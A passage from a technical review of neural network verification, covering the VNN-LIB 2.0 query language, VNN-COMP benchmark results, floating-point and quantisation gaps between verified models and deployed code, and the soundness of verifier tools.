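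VNN-LIB 1.0 was simple partly because it left things out. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) write in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that it had no formal grammar, so the teams' programs accepted different and sometimes incompatible variants. Even people close to the standard describe it differently. Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints, whereas Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as its predecessor. Because there was no formal grammar, both descriptions may be right for the tools each group had in mind.

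Version 1.0 also had no numeric types. The word "Real" in the query above is there by custom, and users could not request an answer for the 32-bit numbers that the aircraft's computer uses. The standard did not define what a query means mathematically, so nobody could prove that a verifier, or a script that generates queries, handles the language correctly.

The restriction users felt most was that a query could refer to only one network, with one input and one output. This rules out any requirement that compares two runs, such as monotonicity or a retrained network staying close to the old one. Users worked around the limit by merging everything into a single ONNX file.

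### Requirements built into the network

Several VNN-COMP benchmarks contain such workarounds. LinearizeNN concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its designers had approximated the network by simple linear formulas, each valid in a small region, and wanted to prove that the approximation was close enough:

Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U

Here A and b define the linear formula, and L and U are the permitted errors. The limits on the output depend on the input, and the designers could not express this dependence in VNN-LIB. So they added a connection that carries the inputs past the network to its output, followed by a layer that calculates the linear formula. The query then needs only fixed limits on the outputs of the enlarged network.

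The ml4acopf benchmark does this on a larger scale. A network predicts how a power grid should share out generation, and its predictions must not violate the grid's physical limits by more than a tolerance. The power on a line depends on the sine and cosine of the difference in voltage angle between its ends, but VNN-LIB has no sines or cosines. The designers therefore added a second part to the network to calculate the violations. The part that makes the predictions contains only matrix multiplications and ReLUs, but the verifier must now also handle sigmoid, quadratic and trigonometric functions.

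This probably makes the proofs harder. In 2026, nine tools solved all 60 LinearizeNN instances, where the added functions are linear. On ml4acopf, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 instances, NeuralSAT 48, PyRAT 40 and NNV 19. The ml4acopf networks also have many more inputs, so the added functions may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

In both benchmarks, the verifier analyses a larger file than the one that would run in the aircraft or the control room, so somebody has to show that the larger file contains the deployed network unchanged. For LinearizeNN, they can do this fairly easily by removing the added layers and comparing the weights. The added layers also contain part of the requirement, so a wrong sign in A would not show up in the VNN-LIB file, where a reviewer would look for it.

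One application in NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming, originally used a tree of small networks, in which the first network's output determined which network ran next. The designers trained one larger network to replace the tree because verifiers could not easily handle this switching, according to their explanation as reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues. A proof about the larger network does not apply to the tree, because the two compute different functions.

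### VNN-LIB 2.0

Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia announced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB language on 14 December 2025. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) lists a formal grammar, a defined meaning for every query, and ready-made programs for reading the files. These programs were between two and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. Roy and colleagues published their paper on the theory in May 2026.

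A query now begins with its version number, declares one or more networks and then states its conditions. Suppose that developers have retrained an ACAS Xu network and want to know whether clear of conflict has become more attractive in the region of Property 3. After the version number, the query could read:

```
(declare-network old
  (declare-input X real [1,5])
  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))

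(declare-network new
  (isomorphic-to old)
  (declare-input U real [1,5])
  (declare-output V real [1,5]))

(assert (== X[0,0] U[0,0]))  ; same distance for both
; ... the same for the other four inputs,
; ... and the limits of Property 3 on X

(assert (> (- Y[0,0] V[0,0]) 0.1))
```

The last line describes an encounter in which the new score for clear of conflict is more than 0.1 below the old one (lower scores are better). A result of "unsatisfiable" would mean that no such encounter exists in the region. The line "isomorphic-to old" states that the networks have the same structure but may have different weights, so the verifier can reuse bounds from one when it analyses the other. For monotonicity, which involves two runs of the same network, the user would write "equal-to" instead.

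The names "old" and "new" are labels, and the user attaches an ONNX file to each when starting the verifier. Roy and colleagues chose this so that a query still works after developers export a network again and the names inside the file change. The exception is conditions on hidden layers. Users can now write these conditions, for instance to constrain the code that passes between the two halves of a network, but must identify the layer's output by its name in the ONNX file, so exporting the network again could break the link.

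Because version 2.0 allows several networks, ml4acopf could put its violation formulas in a second file and leave the first exactly as deployed. It would still need the second file, because version 2.0 adds no sines or cosines. LinearizeNN would need no extra layers, since a condition can now combine inputs and outputs.

Every input and output also has a numeric type. If the user writes "float32", the verifier's answer must hold for 32-bit numbers, including the way they round. The type "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding, as many verifiers already do. The answer may then be wrong for the running program, but the query records that the user accepted this. A condition cannot mix types, so a user who wants to compare a 32-bit network with a version that takes 16-bit inputs can state that the two inputs are equal only by declaring both as "real". This removes the guarantee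 about rounding in a comparison where rounding might matter.

### Separating the language from ONNX

A VNN-LIB query depends on a network in a separate file, whereas an SMT-LIB query contains the whole problem. The format of the network file keeps changing and has no formal definition. Roy and colleagues deal with this by defining VNN-LIB in terms of what they call a network theory, a list of everything the language needs from a network format: which types of number exist, how to tell whether a network has the declared shape, how to refer to a node's output, and which mathematical function each network computes. They leave the entries in this list open, and each version of ONNX supplies its own. If a new version adds a type of number, the language does not have to change.

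For a set of networks M, the meaning of a query is then the statement

there are inputs X for which every condition holds, given the outputs that M computes from X.

The verifier reads the ONNX version from the network file. If a query involves networks that use different ONNX versions, the verifier currently has to stop with an error, which could be a nuisance for developers who want to compare an old network with a new one.

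This neatly solves the problem of maintaining the standard, but what a query means still depends on which function the ONNX file computes. Nobody has yet written the entry defining that function in full.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker. Agda accepts the definitions only if they fit together, which rules out ambiguities that are hard to spot in prose. This check does not cover any verifier, or whether a query matches what the engineer meant, but the Agda version could be a starting point for proofs that a verifier or query generator follows the standard.

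### Who uses the new version

Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 regular benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions of the language. The tools could handle most of the new files and fell back on the old ones when they met something unfamiliar, so the regular results do not show who has fully adopted version 2.0. Four of the six extended benchmarks are more informative because they came only in the new version. Each had 50 instances, and six of the 13 tools solved at least some of them:

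| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, non-linear | 50 | 49 | 49 | – | 19 | 39 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | 38 | 40 | 32 | – | – |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 50 | – |
| Smart turn, multimodal | 50 | 50 | – | – | – | – |

The last column shows results for a new tool from the developers of NNV, rewritten in Python. For the last two benchmarks, every answer was a counterexample. A tool can find one by running the networks many times, so these two rows show only that the tool could read the query and check an answer. The ACAS Xu benchmark with isomorphic networks is a better test. On it, α,β-CROWN completed 46 proofs, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 34 and CORA 28, so at least four tools can prove properties of networks in this new kind of query.

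The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year. The added layers may outlast the old format, since the 2026 descriptions of LinearizeNN and ml4acopf still include them. Teams that have not rewritten their tools can use a Python package from VNN-LIB that converts new queries into the format used in earlier competitions, though this presumably works only for queries that the old format could express.

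VNN-LIB also appears in commercial engineering software. The 2026 release of MathWorks' tools includes a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, which is the sixth step in a series on verifying these networks.

### Requirements that have no formula

Property 3 was easy to write because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A camera network's input is instead a list of brightness values. A requirement such as "if there is a pedestrian ahead, report a pedestrian" needs a condition P that is true for exactly the lists that show a pedestrian. Nobody can write that condition, and if they could, the condition itself would detect pedestrians and the network would be unnecessary.

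The usual substitute is to collect images x₁, x₂, … that people have labelled as pedestrians and use the small regions around them:

‖x − x₁‖ ≤ ε or ‖x − x₂‖ ≤ ε or …

Cordeiro and colleagues note that training sets contain thousands to hundreds of millions of items, too many to write into a specification. They wanted a language that could refer to a dataset directly, but the grammar of version 2.0 doesn't allow this. In practice, each image gets its own query, so the requirement becomes local robustness around chosen images. At least ten of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 test image-recognition networks, and all ten check whether the network still recognises an image after some change to it.

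The samples can be very small. The traffic sign task has 43 kinds of sign, but its benchmark has only 45 instances, made from three networks, three images for each network and five sizes of permitted change for each image. In 2026 no tool proved any of the instances, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36. Yet two of the three networks recognise more than 95% of the German signs in their designers' tests.

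One way to avoid choosing images is to require robustness everywhere, so that any two similar inputs get the same decision. Every useful classifier breaks this rule, because there must be a boundary somewhere between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", with almost identical images on either side. A weaker rule applies only where the network is confident:

confidence(f(x)) ≥ κ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ decision(f(x)) = decision(f(x′))

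A user can state this in version 2.0 with two copies of one network, if someone supplies a way to calculate the confidence. But the rule covers every list of brightness values. Nearly all of these look like static on a screen, and an engineer would learn little from a counterexample of that kind. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour for inputs that never occur in operation.

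Another approach is to use a second network in place of the missing formula. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the original. The input condition is a range of distances, as in ACAS Xu. Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved 20 of the 21 instances. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it would not cover a lorry with a reflective tank if the generator never learned to produce one.

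The same difficulty arises with language. The safeNLP benchmark includes a small network that must recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The designers reworded each question in several ways, converted each version into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box containing them. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances and found 662 counterexamples. Each counterexample is a point in a box and may not correspond to any sentence.

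### Are robustness properties safety requirements?

One argument for robustness proofs is that they need no definition of a pedestrian, only a person's label for each image. A failed proof often produces an altered image that developers can examine. Collins Aerospace calls assessing correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. The robustness properties in its benchmark let sensor readings vary by 5% to 40%. An engineer can justify the size of the input region by comparing such a percentage with the sensor's known error.

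The objection is that no analysis of road hazards would produce a requirement about ε. Such an analysis might require the car to detect a pedestrian at 40 metres in rain at night. Rain, darkness and an unusual posture each change an image by far more than verifiers can handle. One misread image may be harmless, since a camera takes many every second. The dangerous case is a person whom the network never recognises, perhaps because they are carrying a large box. The network may robustly classify every image of that person as background.

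This objection is right about the main requirement, but robustness proofs can still support a narrower one, for example that noise from a particular camera does not change the network's decision. Engineers can measure the noise and derive ε from it, so the value is not arbitrary. They also have to sample images at random from the conditions in which the network will be used, because a proof for one image does not cover others. The share of sampled images with a proof then estimates how often the noise leaves the decision unchanged, which makes the proofs part of a statistical argument.

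## From the verified model to the software that runs

A verifier's proof is about the mathematical function that an ONNX file describes, but an aircraft runs a compiled program. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the implementation gap. They point out that most verification publications implicitly assume that a guarantee about the ONNX version also holds for the original network.

### From the training framework to the processor

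Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research centre ONERA took two networks from the training framework Keras to ONNX, then to C code, and finally to an NXP T1042, a processor for embedded systems. One network estimates an aircraft's weight and the other estimates the loads on it. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*.

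The engineers always had to adjust the exported files manually, because code generators accept only some of the operations that ONNX allows. Neither of the two open-source generators, ACETONE and onnx2c, could handle the recurrent layers of the weight estimator, so the engineers rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a commercial design tool that generates C code. A proof about the ONNX file would not have covered mistakes in the rebuilt version.

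| Step | What can change | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Export to ONNX | The meaning or settings of an operation | ONNX's model checker, for the form of the file; a comparison of outputs before and after |
| Optimisation | Layers merge, which changes the rounding | A comparison of outputs; a verifier that compares two networks |
| Quantisation | Every weight and intermediate value | QEBVerif, which limits the change in the output |
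| Code generation | The order of operations; overflows and memory errors | Software verifiers such as ESBMC and CBMC |
| Compilation | Some operations combine or use extra digits | The test set, run on the target processor |
| Execution | The time taken; the order of parallel additions | OTAWA, which calculates the longest possible running time; repeated runs |

Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels at which two versions of a network can agree. At the lowest level, they use the same mathematical formulas. The next levels add the same number formats, then the same order of operations, and finally the same use of the hardware, which makes the outputs identical to the last bit. To reach the highest level, developers would have to reverse-engineer the training framework and repeat the work whenever the framework changed. The engineers instead allowed the outputs to differ by a small amount,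 which they derived from the network's accuracy requirements.

### What an ONNX file leaves open

An ONNX file lists a network's operations, the connections between them and the weights. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counts 193 kinds of operation, called operators. Many definitions are too loose for a proof. Cordeiro and colleagues found that convolution, the main operation in image networks, was defined only as an operator that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Other definitions refer the reader to software such as NumPy or PyTorch for the details.

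The operator definitions also keep changing. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 149 additions and 217 updates over 18 versions of the operator list. By 2026 the list had reached version 27, according to *MCU*, STMicroelectronics' page on its microcontroller tools. Those tools support only some of the operators, and CAISAR supports a subset of version 13. A developer may therefore need one export for the verifier and another for the compiler, and must then show that both files compute the same function.

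A file can pass the official ONNX model checker and still contain operations that break the specification, because the checker is a "best-effort" service, according to ONNX's security assurance case (ONNX, 2026).

A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is trying to define ONNX's operators precisely. It formed in 2024 to write a safety-related profile, a restricted version of ONNX with exact rules. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Critical Software, Airbus, Thales, ONERA, CEA and the University of Minho among the members.

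*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a public code collection from one branch of this work, illustrates the method. For each operator, the researchers first write a description in words, formulas and examples. They then write two formal versions in Why3, a tool for proving programs correct. The first defines what the operator computes, and the second is a program that computes it. They prove that the program agrees with the definition, then extract C code from the program. The collection covers operators such as addition and the sigmoid, and includes one small complete model, a logistic regression.

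Critical Software also describes a second paper, which defines how the operators in an ONNX file work together. The company suggests using the verified code as a reference for testing faster implementations. This would help even developers who never run the verified code in a product.

The profile still appeared unfinished in early December 2026. A talk at DATE, a 2026 conference on chip and system design, was to present "initial results", according to its programme entry, *SONNX*. Roy and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the group had not announced a release date. The two papers cover individual operators and how they connect, but do not amount to a standard that a manufacturer could cite.

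### Why the order of operations matters

Even a precise mathematical definition does not settle what a program will compute. The usual 32-bit format stores a number with 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, it can represent only multiples of 8. The position of the brackets then changes the result of a simple sum:

(100000000 − 100000000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100000000 + (−100000000 + 1) = 100000000 − 100000000 = 0

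The bracket in the second line should equal −99,999,999. This is not a multiple of 8, so the processor rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. If a network reported an obstacle whenever the result exceeded 0.5, its output would depend on where the brackets were placed.

Rounding errors are normally far smaller. In ACAS Xu, a distance near 1,500 feet becomes an input of about −0.30, where neighbouring 32-bit values are the equivalent of 0.002 feet apart. But each node adds up many products, and the errors pass through every later layer.

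ONNX specifies which numbers to add but not in what order. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and computes those parts at the same time. If it combines the partial sums in the order they finish, the same program can produce slightly different results from the same input.

Layer fusion also changes the rounding. Many image networks follow a convolution with a step that multiplies its result by a fixed number s. Without fusion, the program calculates s × (w × x), where w is a weight and x an input, and rounds after each multiplication. To save time, an optimiser can calculate s × w in advance and store the rounded result as a new weight, which the program then multiplies by x. The two calculations are mathematically equivalent, but their results may differ in the last digits.

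Software libraries also have several algorithms for convolution. One computes the products in a plain loop, while others use matrix multiplication, Fourier transforms or Winograd's method. Winograd's method first adds and subtracts inputs to reduce the number of multiplications, so its intermediate values are different. Some software chooses the algorithm automatically based on the workload. Cordeiro and colleagues report that PyTorch and Keras let developers keep this choice fixed, but ONNX Runtime, the standard program for running ONNX files, does not.

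Even for a single node, a property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail in floating-point arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version can. When x goes from 15 to about 15.000003, the output drops from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. A proof that the formula is monotonic would therefore not hold for the program.

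### Proofs that fail for the running program

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate proofs about whole networks. They took a trained network that a complete verifier had reported as robust around certain inputs and found nearby inputs that the running program classified differently.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested how far a running network can depart from its mathematical model. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 nodes, and deliberately altered copies of it. One copy classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run with PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed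 images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten.

The researchers then ran eight verifiers, including earlier versions of the CROWN family, in ten set-ups on the first 100 test images. In every set-up, the verifier missed both the harmful behaviour in the copy that depended on precision and a possible failure in a copy sensitive to the order of addition. None of the eight environments the researchers tried had triggered the failure that depended on addition order. The verifiers were meant to be sound only for the mathematical model.

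These networks were built to mislead, so the results don't show how often an ordinary network would fail. Murray (2026) provides evidence on that in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, which examines a certifier (a program that checks robustness around individual inputs) whose code other researchers had formally verified. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, but it assumes that the network makes none either.

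Murray found false certificates for three normally trained image networks in 32-bit arithmetic. The input changes involved were between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far smaller than the 0.141 to 0.3 allowed in the usual tests of these networks. At the usual sizes, he found no certified test image that a permitted change could make the network misclassify. With 16-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates for changes as large as 0.009.

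The outcome was different when an attacker controlled the weights. An altered digit network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the usual size were false. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. The search could have missed other false certificates.

Rounding is therefore probably a small risk for most inputs when a manufacturer trains its own network and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic, though the proof does not rule it out. The risk is greater with weights from an outside supplier, with shorter number formats, or when a property holds only narrowly. In VNN-COMP 2025, some counterexamples behaved differently on different hardware.

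### Leaving a margin for rounding

A developer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger property. Property 3 of ACAS Xu requires some other advisory to have a lower score than clear of conflict. Suppose that a verifier proves that, throughout the region, some other score is lower by at least m. If every score in the running program is within e of its exact value, rounding can reduce the difference by at most 2e. The property therefore still holds in the program if

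m > 2e

The query to the verifier needs only a small change. Finding a value of e that holds for every input in the region is harder, because comparing outputs on a test set gives only the largest difference in that set.

Murray's own certifier calculates such a limit for robustness. It starts with the lead of the winning class over another class and subtracts the most that a permitted change of input could take away. It then subtracts the largest possible rounding errors at the original input and at the changed one. The certificate stands if

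lead − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

is true for every other class. Here ε is the size of the permitted change, and L, the Lipschitz constant, limits how quickly the lead can shrink as the input changes. Suppose that the lead is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3. The changed input can reduce the lead by 1.5, which leaves 0.5. Rounding errors of up to 0.1 at each input would not matter, but errors of up to 0.3 at each would prevent a certificate.

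Murray ran the method on fully connected networks with 216,000 parameters or more, in 32-bit arithmetic:

| Task | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding | With extra measurements | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% | 2 to 5 ms |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% | 4 to 9 ms |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% | 6 to 14 ms |
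| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% | 4 to 14 ms |

For the extra measurements, developers also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and use the actual difference to tighten the limit. The times are for a laptop without a graphics processor. The certifier also needs a few seconds to about three minutes to prepare each network.

Allowing for rounding only slightly reduces the number of inputs that can be certified, except on the colour photographs. Those inputs are large compared with the permitted change, so the bound on the rounding error is large compared with the top class's lead over the others, which must exceed it. In 64-bit arithmetic the allowance did not reduce the number certified, while in 16-bit arithmetic the certifier could not certify any inputs.

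The bound on rounding error holds for any order of addition, so it covers a graphics processor that adds in parallel. It assumes that each operation rounds in the standard way and covers only fully connected layers. Extending it to convolutions would probably require separate bounds for methods such as Winograd's, which do more than reorder a sum.

According to Murray, ERAN is the only other public verifier that allows for rounding in networks of this size. When ERAN allowed for 32-bit rounding, the share of colour photographs that the network classified correctly and ERAN could prove robust fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even with settings that favoured ERAN. It took 172 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor. Murray also mentions FMIPVerify, which uses integer programming, but its developers tested it only on images of 7 × 7 pixels and on much smaller networks.

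Most VNN-COMP verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, treat the network as a function on real numbers. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users request a result for 32-bit arithmetic, but the verifier must support it.

### Quantised networks and comparisons between versions

Quantisation replaces the weights and intermediate values with integers, usually eight-bit, to save memory and time. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.374 becomes the integer 37, which stands for 0.37. Integers add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the available digits, so adding them in parallel no longer affects the result. Szász and colleagues suggest that a related format, fixed-point arithmetic, might allow proofs that hold in operation.

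A quantised network computes a different function from the original, so a proof about the original does not carry over unless someone bounds the difference or verifies the quantised network directly. Direct verification needs other methods because tools built for real numbers do not represent integer arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two approaches, one that translates each bit into logic and one that uses integer programming.

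QEBVerif instead tries to prove that, for every input in a region, the quantised network's output stays within a chosen distance of the original's. It first calculates a range for the difference layer by layer, and uses integer programming if that range is too wide. The proven distance could serve as e in the margin condition. But Murray notes that methods for comparing a network with its quantised version usually assume that both run in exact arithmetic, so the rounding in any remaining floating-point steps needs a separate allowance.

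Valot and colleagues compared versions by testing. They used the designers' accuracy requirements to calculate how far the implementation's outputs could move from the trained network's. For the weight estimator, the largest permitted error was 1.0 and the trained network's largest error was 0.55, which left about 0.44 for the implementation. The strictest requirement was that R², the share of the variation in weight that the network explains, be at least 0.83. The trained network's R² was 0.841, so by their calculation no output could move by more than 0.008. The same reasoning gave a limit of 0.015 for the load estimator.

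These two limits seem too generous. The formula uses the network's average signed error, in which positive and negative errors cancel, whereas in the worst case the implementation could make every error larger. With the average absolute error, the limit comes to about 0.003 for both networks. The largest differences in the tests were:

| Version | Weight estimator | Load estimator |
|---|---|---|
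| 32-bit, ONNX Runtime on a server | 0.0000007 | 0.0000003 |
| 32-bit, C code on the embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | 0.01 (too large) |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 (too large) | 0.03 (too large) |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 (too large) | 0.1 (too large) |

The notes in brackets follow Valot and colleagues, who count 0.01 as too large despite their limit of 0.015, presumably because the published figures are rounded. The stricter limit would make 16-bit floating point borderline for the weight estimator but would not affect the 32-bit versions, whose differences are thousands of times smaller. Both networks failed with 10-bit integers, so the usual eight bits would probably require retraining or a better quantisation method.

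The engineers used 4,288 test inputs for one network and 2,000 for the other. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the test set, as EASA suggests, may not be enough to check an implementation, and propose that future work prove the limit.

### Verifying the C code

A software verifier avoids these separate allowances by analysing the program itself. ESBMC and CBMC translate C code into a logical formula that includes every rounding step, then search for an input that violates a stated condition. They can also detect ordinary programming faults, such as reading beyond the end of an array.

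Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers, including these two, on 912 small C programs with known answers. The programs ranged from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one definite answer in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Supplying explicit code for mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent made little difference.

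Even small networks are difficult for these tools because each 32-bit multiplication becomes a large formula, and a network contains thousands of multiplications. Earlier researchers cited by Manino and colleagues could not prove that two methods of matrix multiplication agree for arrays larger than 10 × 10 × 10. By contrast, α,β-CROWN can prove narrow properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but only for the network's mathematical model.

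For functions with a single 32-bit input, Manino and colleagues obtained many of the correct answers by trying all roughly four billion values. This is a complete proof for an activation function on one particular system. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, which have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, too many to check this way.

The main annual competition for software verifiers has included the benchmark since its 2026 edition, which may encourage improvements. An earlier version led to large gains for most tools between 2023 and 2024, though the new version had a smaller effect at first. For now, developers could use these tools to check individual functions and layers, and rely on other methods for the whole network.

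### Generating predictable code

ACETONE, a code generator from ONERA, makes the program easier to analyse. It turns each layer into plain C code that runs in a fixed order and stores its results in memory reserved in advance. Reviewers can compare the code with the network's description layer by layer. ACETONE accepts only feed-forward networks with fixed weights.

Because the code has no unpredictable steps, a tool called OTAWA can calculate an upper limit on its running time. An aircraft system needs this limit to guarantee a response in time. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) applied OTAWA to an image network modelled on Google's GoogLeNet and obtained a limit of 29 billion processor cycles on one core. At one billion cycles a second, that is 29 seconds, far too long for most uses in flight.

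Aït-Aïssa and colleagues therefore extended ACETONE to divide the layers among several cores. The generator schedules the layers in advance, and each core waits for the data it needs. With four cores, the calculated limit fell by only 8%, to 26.8 billion cycles, because two large convolutions at the start account for 83% of the work and the method cannot split a layer. In the part of the network with parallel branches, the calculated limit fell by 46%, and the time measured on a four-core processor fell by 31%.

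OTAWA does not support that processor, so the researchers calculated the limits for a different one. They also assumed a safety margin instead of analysing in detail how the cores delay each other when they use the same memory. A manufacturer would need that analysis and a calculation for the original processor before it could rely on the limits.

Fixing the timetable also removes a source of rounding differences. Each layer still runs on one core, in the same order every time, so dividing the layers among cores should not change the results. Reproducible results are harder to obtain on graphics processors. *TAO* (2025) mentions software libraries that always add in the same order, but they are considerably slower and require considerable engineering work. It also mentions FPRev, a tool that works out the order in which existing software adds numbers.

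Knowing the order of operations could make the proof stronger. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic gives valid limits for the running program if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. They suspect that finding the worst possible order is too hard in general. ACETONE's C code specifies one order, which a verifier could follow, but the compiler must then preserve it. Valot and colleagues compiled their C code without optimisation, which makes reordering less likely but usually makes a program slower.

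## Whether a verifier's answer can be trusted

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. If it reports a counterexample, anyone can run the network on that input and see whether the output breaks the property. If it reports a proof, running the network on a single input can't confirm the result, so an engineer must either trust the verifier or ask for a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check. Manufacturers would most like to submit proofs for certification, but proofs are harder to check than counterexamples.

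### Errors in the 2025 competition

For most VNN-COMP benchmarks, nobody knows the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the reported counterexample. If the output violates the property, the tool that reported a proof was wrong. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

In 2025 the organisers found that some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another, because of rounding. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice. One scoring required a counterexample to break the property exactly on the organisers' machine, while the other let it miss by up to 0.000001:

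| Tool | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, with tolerance | Benchmark with the extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no errors in either scoring.

The more lenient rule produced more errors because it is lenient only towards counterexamples, and each one that the organisers accept can show another tool's proof to be false. Suppose the property is y ≤ 2.5, and one tool finds an input for which y is 2.5000003 on its own graphics processor but 2.4999998 on the organisers' machine. The organisers accept this input as a counterexample only if they apply the tolerance, and it then counts against every tool that reported a proof.

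The CIFAR-100 benchmark results show how much the tolerance matters. Without it, α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples and NNV for 190 proofs. That makes 219 answers for only 200 instances, so both tools earned points for contradictory answers on at least 19 of them. NNV had the top score on this benchmark. With the tolerance, it lost points on exactly 19 instances and its score fell to zero. NNV's statistical mode may explain its mistakes.

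A tolerance can also make a correct proof look false. If the true maximum of y were 2.4999995, the property would hold, but an input that reached this maximum would still count as a counterexample under the tolerance. The higher error counts may therefore include some correct proofs. This is unlikely for the 30 extra errors on SoundnessBench, because its designers built a counterexample into every instance.

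SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, accounts for most of the errors, and its developer describes its proofs as unsound. It runs the network on many well-spread inputs, then uses an optimiser to search for even larger and smaller outputs. If the range it finds satisfies the property, it reports a proof, but the true range can be wider. On safeNLP, SobolBox reported proofs for 816 of the 1,080 instances, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 647. An engineer who saw only the word "unsatisfiable" could not tell such an answer from a real proof.

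### New rules and new errors in 2026

The organisers changed the check again for 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample's input must now meet the property's input limits with no tolerance, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If that output violates the property outright, the counterexample can refute other tools' proofs. If it falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools' proofs. This protects correct proofs, but a false proof can now go unrefuted if the other tools find only borderline counterexamples.

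The 2026 report lists 1,135 errors, most of which do not undermine proofs. A new tool called Agate had 955. Its developer, David Shriver, explains that a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out. Running the network on a counterexample exposes such mistakes immediately. NeuralSAT had 94 errors, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, and the University of New South Wales tool ACT 10. SobolBox had two, while CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. The list does not separate false proofs from missing or invalid counterexamples, although only false proofs could lead to an unsafe network being used.

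The competition can also miss false proofs. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of the benchmark of small image transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full marks because nobody found a counterexample, but the competition has no way to tell whether ACT's proofs are all correct. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the instances with counterexamples that they could find, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. In 2023 Marabou also reported proofs for 100% of a transformer benchmark from the same team, and the organisers later found that result unsound.

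### Tests with known answers

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, address this problem by training networks with counterexamples that only the designers know about. They start with a random input and its correct class, and pick a second point near the edge of the permitted region around that input. They then train the network to misclassify the second point by a small margin while classifying the rest of the region correctly, including the points that an attack program found hardest to classify correctly in the previous 300 rounds of training.

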